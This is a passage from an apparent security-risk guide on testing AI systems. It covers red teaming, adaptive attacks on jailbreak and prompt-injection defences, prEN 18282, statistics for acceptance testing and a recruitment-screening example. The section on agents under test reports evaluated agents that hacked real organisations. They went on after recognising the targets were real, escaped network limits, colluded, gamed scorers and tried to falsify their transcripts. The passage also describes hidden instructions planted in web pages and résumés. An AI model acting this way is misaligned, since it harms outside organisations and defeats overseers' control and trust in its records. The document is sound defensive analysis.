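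A robustness evaluation measures how often a model gives wrong answers when its inputs change in a specified way, for example by at most *ε* per pixel. The resulting rate matters only if real attackers make similar changes, and the evaluation usually leaves out the software and people around the model.

Red teamers start with an attacker's goal and choose their own means, and any route to the goal counts as a finding. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that this approach can expose gaps in procedures and human behaviour as well as technical flaws. A red team may find nothing because it was less inventive than the attackers.

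| Test | What it assumes | Possible finding at the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Somebody has already described the flaw | The server runs an outdated machine learning library |
| Penetration test | The agreed scope includes the paths an attacker would use | A tester uses a stolen password to copy the filter's weights |
| Robustness evaluation | Attackers change inputs in the specified way | 40% of payments pass after small changes to amount and time |
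| Red teaming | The testers are as inventive as the attackers | Merchants can label a payment as a refund, which the filter never checks |

People often say they are "red teaming" a language model when they send it prompts from a public collection, which is closer to a robustness evaluation. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that an attack success rate describes one test session and may not be reproducible, and that it can mislead if the prompts are unrelated to the application. A customer who receives a red-team result should therefore ask what the prompts were about and whether the testers could change their approach after a failure.

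### Penetration without a break-in

A penetration tester can normally point to something obtained, such as a file or an administrator's account, but a tester who gets a disguised payment past a fraud filter has only a wrong decision to show. In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed counting some wrong decisions as penetration, which they define as inducing "AI-governed behavior that violates one or more operational objectives" by a route open to the attacker in a stated threat model.

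AI-governed behaviour is anything a learned model materially shapes, including what other software and people do with its output. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system should preserve even under attack. The tester has to state the attacker's access and abilities, show a path that such an attacker could take, record the resulting behaviour, and identify the objective it violated. For example, changing the model's weights is a valid path for an attacker who has broken into the model repository, but not for one who has only a customer's access.

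The proposed test has six steps:

1. Define objectives precisely enough to test. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague.
2. Map the behaviour that affects each objective.
3. Identify the inputs, data and tools that the attacker can influence.
4. Decide in advance which behaviour counts as a failure, and how serious it is.
5. Run attack scenarios, repeating them if the system's answers vary.
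6. Report the whole chain from the attacker's action to the violated objective, with the model version, number of trials, success rate and recommended fixes.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up threat reports and recommends how urgently to respond. Its objective is that no serious incident is closed or downgraded without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker has no account and cannot change the model, but can write a web page that the assistant will read while investigating. The page contains instructions for automated systems to treat the alert as a false alarm.

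The tester first runs the alert without the attacker's text to check that the assistant escalates it, then runs it repeatedly with the text. If the assistant then recommends closing the incident, the attacker has succeeded without breaking into anything. Permission for the test has to cover planted documents and the assistant's tools as well as servers, because an assistant connected to real accounts could do real damage.

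This example is invented, and the paper reports no test results. The steps are still more useful than a finding that "the model was fooled", because the owner learns which attacker could fool the model and what would go wrong as a result.

### Ordinary errors and the meaning of the word

The proposal has five possible outcomes, which separate attacks from ordinary model errors. The examples in the table apply them to the fraud filter.

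| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Disguised payments repeatedly pass from an ordinary merchant account |
| Conditional penetration | They pass only when the company shows merchants the fraud score |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The disguise lowers the fraud score, but the filter still rejects the payment |
| Model failure unrelated to security | The filter rejects an honest customer's holiday booking |
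| No observed penetration | None of the disguises in the test works |

Telling an attack from an error takes more care than the example suggests. Suppose the security assistant wrongly downgrades 10% of serious incidents without any attack. It will probably rate the incident correctly in a single run without the planted text. But if the tester runs the alert 20 times with the text, there is a 32% chance of at least three downgrades even if the text has no effect. The tester should run the alert equally often with and without the text, and report both downgrade rates.

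Evasion also has a borderline case, in which the attacker relies on errors the model would make anyway. If 5% of undisguised fraudulent payments pass the filter, a fraudster can send 20 and expect one to get through. The fraudster has a feasible path and the company loses money, but it is doubtful that the fraudster induced the error. A strict reader could call this a model failure and leave it out of the security report, although the fraud team would want to know about it.

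One could also object that the proposal stretches the word "penetration". A manager who reads that testers penetrated the security assistant will probably imagine an intruder in the network. Under the proposal, spammers would also seem to penetrate a mail provider's spam filter all day, since each message that gets through would count.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues would answer that the conditions keep the term narrow. If the spam filter's objective is to let through no more than one spam message in 1,000, one spam message getting through does not violate it. The extension is also smaller than it looks, because testers of ordinary websites already report abuse of permitted functions, such as ordering minus one item from an online shop to get a refund.

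But this reply gives a lot of power to whoever writes the objectives. A 40% attack success rate is acceptable if the payment company's objective is to stop at least half of all disguised payments, but it is a confirmed penetration if the objective is to stop 99%. Before the test, the company has to decide how much resistance is enough, and the definition does not help it choose the number.

The definition is also too narrow in one respect. Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat conventional penetration as a special case of it, but a thief who copies the weights with a stolen password does not make the model do anything. Model extraction also fits the definition poorly, because the model answers every query correctly. A team should therefore keep the conventional criterion for stolen files and accounts, and report behavioural failures separately. It can still use the six steps, and not calling every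 failure a penetration would also avoid alarming the manager.

### The tests in prEN 18282

prEN 18282 is probably the fullest attempt to put such tests into a standard. CEN-CENELEC intends it mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. ETSI EN 304 223, the published European baseline, covers systems that rely on deep neural networks, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). The scope of prEN 18282 has no such limit, so it would also apply to a credit model built from decision trees.

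The free preview contains the draft's table of contents, introduction, scope and many of its definitions. The text of the requirements is in the paid version, which starts at €149.80 for the German edition. The headings show which subjects a provider has to address, but not how demanding the requirements are.

The draft starts with the system's circumstances, including its purpose, assets and conditions of use, then moves through vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and documentation. For example, a lender might note that its credit model learns from records bought from a data company (circumstances), that the lender cannot verify each record (vulnerability), and that someone at the data company could falsify some (threat). The lender then decides whether the resulting risk is relevant, chooses a measure such as comparing the records with a second source, and tests whether false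 records still get through.

In prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC uses "control" more narrowly than ISO/IEC 27001 does. The general term is "measure", and a measure can prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack. A control is a measure that limits or contains the consequences over time. Adversarial training would be a control in the lender's Statement of Applicability but probably a preventive measure under prEN 18282, so the lender should not copy one list into the other unchanged.

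The testing clause has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and composite and red-team testing. These largely match the groups of attacks in the clause on measures, except that threats to generative AI have a heading only in the measures clause. Prompt injection testing may come under adversarial or red-team testing, but a provider that works only from the headings could overlook it.

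The definitions raise a similar problem for evasion. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from a typical one. The cropped and stretched logos on the phishing pages described earlier may not count as small changes. The draft's definition of model evasion doesn't limit the size of the change, so a provider that tests against evasion in general would include these pages.

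The standard has separate headings for attacker knowledge, life cycle triggers for testing, and acceptance criteria. According to its scope statement, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. However, the section on acceptance criteria fits on a single page shared with four other headings. That leaves little room for numerical limits on each kind of attack, so the provider will probably have to set its own.

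### What followed the enquiry

On 7 May 2026, CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. Consultation ran until 14 July in Lithuania and 15 July in Germany. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a formal vote normally follows, but the committee can skip it by using a shortcut for delayed drafts that the technical board approved in October 2025.

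If the committee takes this route, it will leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A security tester who complained in June that the acceptance criteria were too vague might therefore find them unchanged in the published standard. The committee is due to start work on the next version straight after publication.

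No result of the enquiry appears to be public. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, still listed the draft as under development in early September, and a standards directory listed CEN-CENELEC's text under its draft number in mid-November. The planned publication date was 12 January 2027, but the catalogue entry giving that date was written before the enquiry closed. A draft does not automatically skip the formal vote. EN 18286, the related standard on quality management, went through one in June 2026.

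On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard gives providers the presumption of conformity with the AI Act only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. If prEN 18282 kept to its schedule and took as long to go from adoption to entry into force, providers could rely on it from about April 2027. Until then, a provider can use its headings as a checklist but should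 not claim to conform to the standard.

### Attacks designed against the defence

Suppose the payment company retrains its filter and tests it on the same 100 disguised payments that fooled the old one, and only two now pass. The new filter blocks 98 known payments, but a fraudster whose payment fails will change it and try again. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence, designs the attack to get round it and learns from failures.

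Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared the two approaches on 12 recent defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. They used extra instructions, training on known attacks, separate detectors and secret checks. Their designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually after testing with fixed sets of prompts or with attacks they had not adapted to the defence.

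The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, generally used the benchmarks from the original papers. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing time. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. None of the 12 defences withstood the attacks, and the attack success rate was above 90% for most defences. For one defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the researchers' attacks.

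Two defences that help a model keep to its user's task, one of them by marking parts of the text, let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. The improvement in the STRIDE-AI evaluation therefore looks less reassuring, because Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did not adapt their prompts to the defences they had added. An attacker who did might have succeeded much more often.

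The high success rates should not be recorded as likelihoods in a risk register, because Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could fail and did not measure how much effort that took. Their automated attacks on detectors also had access to each detector's confidence score, which a company can hide. But secrecy may not help much, since attacks on one defence with a secret check succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

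In the competition, human participants succeeded on all of a selected set of tasks, while an automated attack succeeded on 69%. The human figure combines the results of hundreds of people, so it does not mean that a typical person would succeed. The practical lesson for a company is to have both people and software attack a defence that it intends to rely on.

Weak defences can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks a company faces. The payment company could therefore run a realistic test to estimate its losses from today's fraudsters, and an adaptive test to find out whether the filter would still work if one of them made a serious effort to get past it.

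For the adaptive test, the company has to describe the defence to the testers, let them revise their attacks, and agree with them on a budget of time and queries. If the testers fail, the report should include the budget, for example by saying that two testers who knew how the filter worked spent ten days on it without success. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

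### How many attempts are enough

The payment company can base its acceptance limit on the losses it will accept. Suppose it expects 2,000 disguised payments a year, loses €500 on each one that passes, and accepts losses of up to €10,000 a year. Then at most 20 of the payments, or 1%, may pass. This limit is only as accurate as the estimate of 2,000, but colleagues can dispute that number, unlike a score of "medium".

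A test gives an estimate of the true success rate. If 40 of 100 disguised payments pass, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests. With 400 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval narrows to about 37% to 43%. Either test is enough to reject a filter that must stop 99% of disguised payments.

A test in which nothing passes is harder to interpret, because the true rate need not be zero. As with repeated attacks, the chance that all *n* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, where *p* is the true rate. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

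(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

This is a one-sided limit. Software that calculates two-sided intervals will give a higher one, near 3.7/*n*.

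To show that the rate is below 1%, the company therefore needs 299 attempts without a success. A longer test can allow one success in 473 attempts, or two in 628. The company has to choose the plan before testing. If it instead runs 299 attempts and extends the test to 473 whenever it sees one success, a filter with a true rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of being accepted, rather than 5%.

Small tests also often fail good filters. A filter that lets through 0.5% of disguised payments is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of stopping all 299 attempts. The company might then spend money improving a filter that already met its limit. A larger test that allows a few successful attempts reduces this problem.

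The calculation requires independent attempts, and repeating a prompt does not provide them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran 50 prompts three times each. If none of the 150 runs had succeeded and all had been independent, the limit would have been about 2%. If every prompt always gave the same result, there would have been only 50 independent attempts, and the limit would have been nearly 6%. A tester should therefore report the number of different attacks as well as the number of runs.

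### What the limit leaves out, and who accepts it

The 3/*n* limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Suppose a tester picks 300 disguises at random from a large collection in which one in 10,000 always works. The test has only a 3% chance of including one that works. If none succeeds, the tester can correctly conclude that the average success rate is below 1%, but a fraudster who finds a disguise that works can use it every time.

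Repeating one kind of attack does not measure a defence's resistance to other kinds. A defence could stop all 3,000 fixed prompts in a test, which puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate of such prompts, and still fail against 95% of adaptive attacks. Testers therefore have to vary the kind of attack and the attacker's access, and list what they did not test.

The testers can report the limit but should not accept the risk, which is the risk owner's job under ISO/IEC 27001. The owner should have agreed the limit before seeing the result. The filter's developers are a poor choice of owner because they have an interest in releasing it.

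The payment company's risk owner would be accepting a success rate of up to 1% for the tested disguises, submitted from an ordinary merchant account to a particular version of the filter. They would also be accepting the risk from everything untested, such as a fraudster with a stolen copy of the weights. A single signature under "residual risk: low" would not distinguish between the two.

The owner can estimate the maximum loss from untested attacks by assuming that every attempt succeeds. With 2,000 attempts a year at €500 each, the loss would be €1 million a year. If that is too much, the company can reduce the damage from each success, for example by delaying payouts to new merchants for a week. Unlike a better filter, the delay works even against a disguise nobody has thought of, provided someone notices the fraud before the payout.

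The owner cannot simply accept the risk if the attack mainly harms other people. A lender may be willing to bear the cost of a poisoned credit model, but a provider of a high-risk system also has to meet its criteria for risks to applicants under the AI Act. In prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC puts risk acceptance and its link to the system's wider risk controls under one heading, which suggests that the security team should not accept such a risk on its own.

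### When to test again

A test result goes out of date when the system changes, and AI systems change often. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list new model versions, revised prompts, changes to the documents a system retrieves, new tools, different permissions and accumulated memory. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating red teaming, especially after a structural change. Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive for most companies, so it helps to decide in advance which tests each change requires.

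| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A retrained or replaced model | All attacks on the model, with a full new sample |
| A new system prompt or source of documents | Prompt injection and leaks of confidential text |
| A new tool or wider permissions for an agent | Scenarios that end with the agent misusing that tool |
| Users can see more of the model's output | Evasion, extraction and membership inference with the new access |
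| A new attack on similar systems becomes public | A version of that attack adapted to the company's own defence |

When a new attack appears, the 95% limit from an earlier test still holds for the old attacks, but fraudsters may have stopped using them.

If the payment company retrains its filter every quarter and wants to show a rate below 1% each time, it needs at least 1,196 attempts a year. A script can submit these cheaply, starting with the disguises that fooled earlier versions. If any of those disguises work again, the company can stop the release at once. Otherwise, it still needs to try new ones, because the developers may have trained the filter on the old ones. Adaptive tests by people cost more, so the company might run them once a year and whenever it changes the defence itself.

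## When the AI system under test is the source of the threat

A fraud filter can only accept or reject a payment, so testing one puts few outsiders at risk, but an agent with tools can do far more. In 2026, agents undergoing security tests by several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised action against organisations not involved in the tests. A team that tests agents therefore has to consider the test itself as a possible cause of incidents, which has no obvious place in the usual lists of threats.

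### Where threats are supposed to come from

ISO/IEC 27005 distinguishes deliberate, accidental and environmental sources of threats. If a company loses a laptop, a thief is a deliberate source, an employee who leaves it on a train is an accidental one, and a flood in the office is an environmental one. The type of source affects how a team judges likelihood and which controls are useful. The team judges the likelihood of theft by what thieves want and can do, and the likelihood of a flood by past weather. Staff training helps prevent employees from forgetting laptops, but it doesn't help with floods.

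Adversarial machine learning deals only with deliberate threat sources, and its threat models put the attacker outside the model. ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 have much the same focus. But in the published accounts of the 2026 incidents, no outsider manipulated the models. The agents did the damage while working on tasks the testers had set.

### Agents that reached real organisations

All the tests measured how well a model could hack, so that its developer could decide which safeguards the model needed. In a common format, capture-the-flag, the model must retrieve a piece of secret text from a simulated system. Testers usually switch off the filters that would block such work for ordinary customers.

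Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found six in which a model had accessed real systems, affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 30 July 2026). In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then gained access to a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an unreleased research model compromised a third company's application.

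These exercises used an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left it open. The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

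In a similar case, Meta's Muse Spark model hacked one company. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the company's internal systems. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident monitor, reports that no damage occurred. Both accounts could be true if the changes were harmless.

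In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. One fictional target shared its name with a real company, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the model mistook the real sites for part of the test and stopped each time before doing further damage. Google said it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. However, those checks took effect only after the model had entered the companies' systems.

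Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with the case at OpenAI, where an agent got past the network restrictions. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and mostly without contact with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained internet access and communicated with each other, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

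METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI attributes the incident to four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were searching for solutions to copy, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. This difference matters for prevention because removing the answers from Hugging Face would not stop an agent looking for clues about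 the scorer. METR's account is independent but limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and did not check OpenAI's own report.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI intentionally gave the agents internet access so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI blames the agent's persistence, hard and sometimes misconfigured tasks, open internet access, and a lack of monitoring designed for the test. It had also not told the agents to leave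 real people alone.

About one in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs led to a breach, while one in 12 of AISI's led to unsanctioned action. AISI's ten cases were nine of the 43 runs by Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are unsuitable for another organisation's risk register because the tests differed in difficulty and internet access. AISI's runs were also not independent, since later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

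### Malfunction, insider or something new

The OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes the Anthropic case as a malfunction, although the monitor warns that its entries are not the OECD's official view. Anthropic similarly describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the model. On this view, the register needs an entry for a misconfigured test environment. The infrastructure manager owns the entry, and the company closes it once somebody has corrected and checked the setting.

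That entry is worth having, but it would probably understate the likelihood. Suppose a test environment has 50 possible network routes and one is open by mistake. A faulty program that tries one route at random has a 2% chance of finding it, while an agent that keeps trying routes until one works is certain to find it. This view also doesn't account well for AISI's case, in which open internet access was deliberate.

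An agent also resembles an insider, since it works within the organisation's environment and often uses accounts the organisation has issued. METR reports that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They also tried to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Whether or not such attempts succeed, a test team should not rely solely on an agent's transcripts and should keep network logs where the agent cannot alter them.

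Recording the agent as an insider gives it an identity, a list of rights, someone who reviews its activity and someone who can revoke its access. Security teams already know how to do this. But insider programmes also look for motives such as debt or resentment, and rely on the fear of dismissal or prosecution. These motives and fears don't apply to an agent. The programmes also deal mostly with one employee or a small group, not 700 agents working together around the clock.

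Others treat these agents as a new source of threat. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls their conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher did not want. OpenAI calls its incident the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation. It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

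It makes sense to treat the AI system as a separate category of threat source mainly because the likelihood of it causing an incident depends on conditions that matter little for employees or servers. OpenAI found that agents took part in the unauthorised message board more often when the test allowed them more reasoning. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its coding product. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage transgressive solutions, though some of its agents behaved the same way on tasks they could have solved as intended. Testers can record and change all these conditions.

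The word "new" can also make an avoidable incident sound unforeseeable. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argues that OpenAI missed warning signs. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

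The standard procedure can accommodate much of each view because it separates threats from vulnerabilities. The agent's pursuit of its task is the threat, and an open network route is a vulnerability. Under ISO/IEC 27005, threats need not be intentional. A company could therefore write an entry like the hypothetical one below, which treats the agent itself as a threat source and borrows controls from insider-threat programmes.

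| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Agent under test, with its usual safeguards switched off |
| Threat | The agent attacks a system outside the exercise |
| Vulnerabilities | Unintended internet access; an account shared by several runs; a task with no solution |
| Conditions that raise the likelihood | More parallel runs, longer runs, harder tasks |
| Loss to the organisation | Investigation, suspended research, claims from others |
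| Harm to others | Stolen data and credentials, cost of cleaning up |
| Controls | Short list of permitted network destinations; live monitoring; separate accounts |
| Authority to stop the test | Security duty officer, at any hour, without asking the research team |

Risk assessors can still only guess how likely such incidents are. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log them systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The logs would be more useful to assessors if companies also published the number of runs and the conditions of each test.

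### Safety or security

One could argue that all of this is a matter for the people responsible for AI safety and doesn't belong in an ISMS. There was no attacker in the usual sense, the trouble began with the models' behaviour, and better training is a large part of the remedy. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

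But Hugging Face had suffered an ordinary security breach, in which an intruder entered its production systems and took credentials and code. It disclosed the incident on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to the breach. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. Hugging Face had to replace credentials and investigate the damage whether the breach came from a criminal gang or an evaluation. The same is true of the organisations in Anthropic's case, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

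The incident therefore belongs in Hugging Face's risk register as an external attack and in OpenAI's as a risk from its own testing. Leaving it to a safety team alone can also keep important information from the people who handle security incidents. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed two days later.

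### What existing controls cover

Several controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 already apply, including the requirement to separate development, test and production environments, which normally protects live data from careless testing. The test environment often gets weaker protection because it contains nothing valuable. Anthropic acknowledges that a test range with only fictional targets may look low-risk. The event-based approach in ISO/IEC 27005 suits this case better than an asset-based one because it starts from sources of risk. An asset-based assessment would rate the range as low-risk, since the assets at risk belong to somebody else.

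Annex A also has a control for protecting systems during audit testing, under which the tester and the responsible managers plan and agree tests of operational systems. It would be safer to apply this control to any test in which an agent could reach an operational system by mistake, although a team that attacks only simulated targets may reasonably think it does not apply. It would also be safer to have someone try all the network routes before the test starts. In Google's case, it would have helped just to check whether a real company already used the fictional target's name.

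Controls on supplier agreements cover a contractor such as Irregular. The agreement should state who checks that the environment is isolated, who monitors the test while it runs, and who keeps the logs. Requiring the supplier to report incidents promptly is not enough, because incidents can go undetected for months. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular detected them until July. An outside evaluator's mistakes can also affect several of its customers at once. Irregular says it has resolved all the known issues on its side.

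NIST's tailoring of AC-06 extends least privilege to agents. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for an internal software service, which OpenAI has since removed from new workloads. Separate credentials would make it easier to see which agent did what and to cut off one without stopping the others. But least privilege limits only the rights an organisation grants, and OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights that nobody had given them. So the network around an agent has to restrict it even if it gains rights it shouldn't have.

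Monitoring is the other safeguard that OpenAI and AISI are both strengthening. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so this result doesn't show how early the system would catch agents that behave differently.

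A penetration tester would need permission from the organisations that the agents entered, and none of these controls provides it. OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own simulated targets, but not on Hugging Face, and no developer can ask every organisation on the internet for consent in advance. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but one of OpenAI's agents described its actions as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect it.

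The developer can at least prepare for failure by deciding who will contact an affected organisation, how quickly, and which logs it will share. Anthropic notified the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents and was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account. The risk owner can accept the cost of this work and of any claims that follow, but cannot accept the remaining risk on behalf of a company that does not know about the test. A developer that cannot keep an agent within the exercise should therefore not run the test.

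## A worked example of a system that screens job applications

Most security teams are more likely to test a recruitment system like the one in NIST's January 2026 outline of control overlays than an agent that can hack. In NIST's use case, a predictive model scans résumés, predicts how well each candidate will do and carries out the initial screening. The organisation updates the model after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. The example below adds a language model that summarises each application. The employer is invented and all figures about it are illustrative, while figures from research are cited with their source.

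### Scope and risk criteria

The employer receives 20,000 applications a year, interviews 2,000 people and hires 400. It built the scoring model itself and retrains it every quarter. The model gives each application a score from 0 to 100, which the applicant can see on the careers website. The language model, which the employer rents from a supplier, marks each requirement in the job advertisement as met or not met. A recruiter reads the score and the summary and decides whom to interview.

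The scope includes both models, the software that extracts text from applications, the careers website and the quarterly retraining. If the employer left out the retraining, it would also leave out most opportunities for poisoning.

The employer puts its own recruitment model into service, so it is probably the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, with duties that apply from 2 December 2027. It therefore needs a scale for harm to applicants as well as one for its own losses. The scale for applicants has two levels because losing an interview is much less serious than losing a job.

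| Scale | What the employer counts | Limit per scenario (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the employer | Expected euros a year | €10,000 |
| Harm to applicants: lost interview | Applicants a year who lose an interview to somebody who manipulated the system | 10 |
| Harm to applicants: serious | Applicants a year who lose a job or suffer something comparable | 0.05, or one in 20 years |

The finance director sets the first limit. The head of compliance sets the other two after consulting staff representatives and some former applicants, and no one assigns a monetary value to a lost interview.

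### Assets and scenarios

The asset list is short:

- the scoring model's weights
- the training records, which are past applications with interview and hiring outcomes
- the language model, held by the supplier, with its version and settings
- the instructions that the employer gives the language model
- incoming applications, which contain personal data
- the correctness of the scores and summaries.

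NIST's entry on baseline configurations (CM-02) is a useful check on this list because it also includes machine learning libraries and the configuration of the data pipeline. The employer adds the text extraction software to the list, which matters more in this example than the model's weights.

The team writes each scenario in the same form.

| Scenario | Source | Access | Weakness | Event | Consequence |
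|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning through the update loop | Recruitment agency paid per hire | Submits 400 applications a year | The model learns from any pattern in the outcomes | The agency teaches the model to favour a phrase | Weak candidates get interviews until somebody notices |
| Evasion by wording | Applicant | Controls the whole file | The software extracts text that people can't see | Hidden keywords raise the score | A better applicant loses an interview |
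| Prompt injection | Applicant | Controls the whole file | The language model may follow instructions in an application | The summary marks unmet requirements as met | A better applicant loses an interview |
| Membership inference | An applicant's present employer | Has the person's résumé and can submit copies | Scores differ for résumés used in training | The score reveals that the person had an interview | The person may lose their job |

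The agency needs no access beyond its ordinary account. It puts the same unusual phrase in the résumés of its 40 strongest candidates, who do well at interview. After retraining, the model associates the phrase with success, and the agency starts adding it to weaker résumés. The 40 records are 2% of the year's interview outcomes. Each record is accurate, so a second person who checks the labels will find no mistakes.

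Hidden keywords count as evasion here because they don't instruct the model to do anything. The team doesn't count it as an attack when an applicant rewrites a résumé using the advertisement's wording in text a recruiter can read, because careers advisers recommend doing that.

### Rating the four scenarios

Recruitment is unusual in having evidence about how often people try to manipulate the system with hidden text. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting software company hireEZ for text that a machine can read but a person can't see. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained hidden skills, experience or other professional content. The rest contained hidden instructions, such as telling the system to rate the candidate 10 out of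 10.

They collected the résumés in two sets. Applying the rates from each set to 20,000 applications gives 8 to 23 hidden instructions a year. The employer enters 20 attempts at prompt injection and 180 at evasion.

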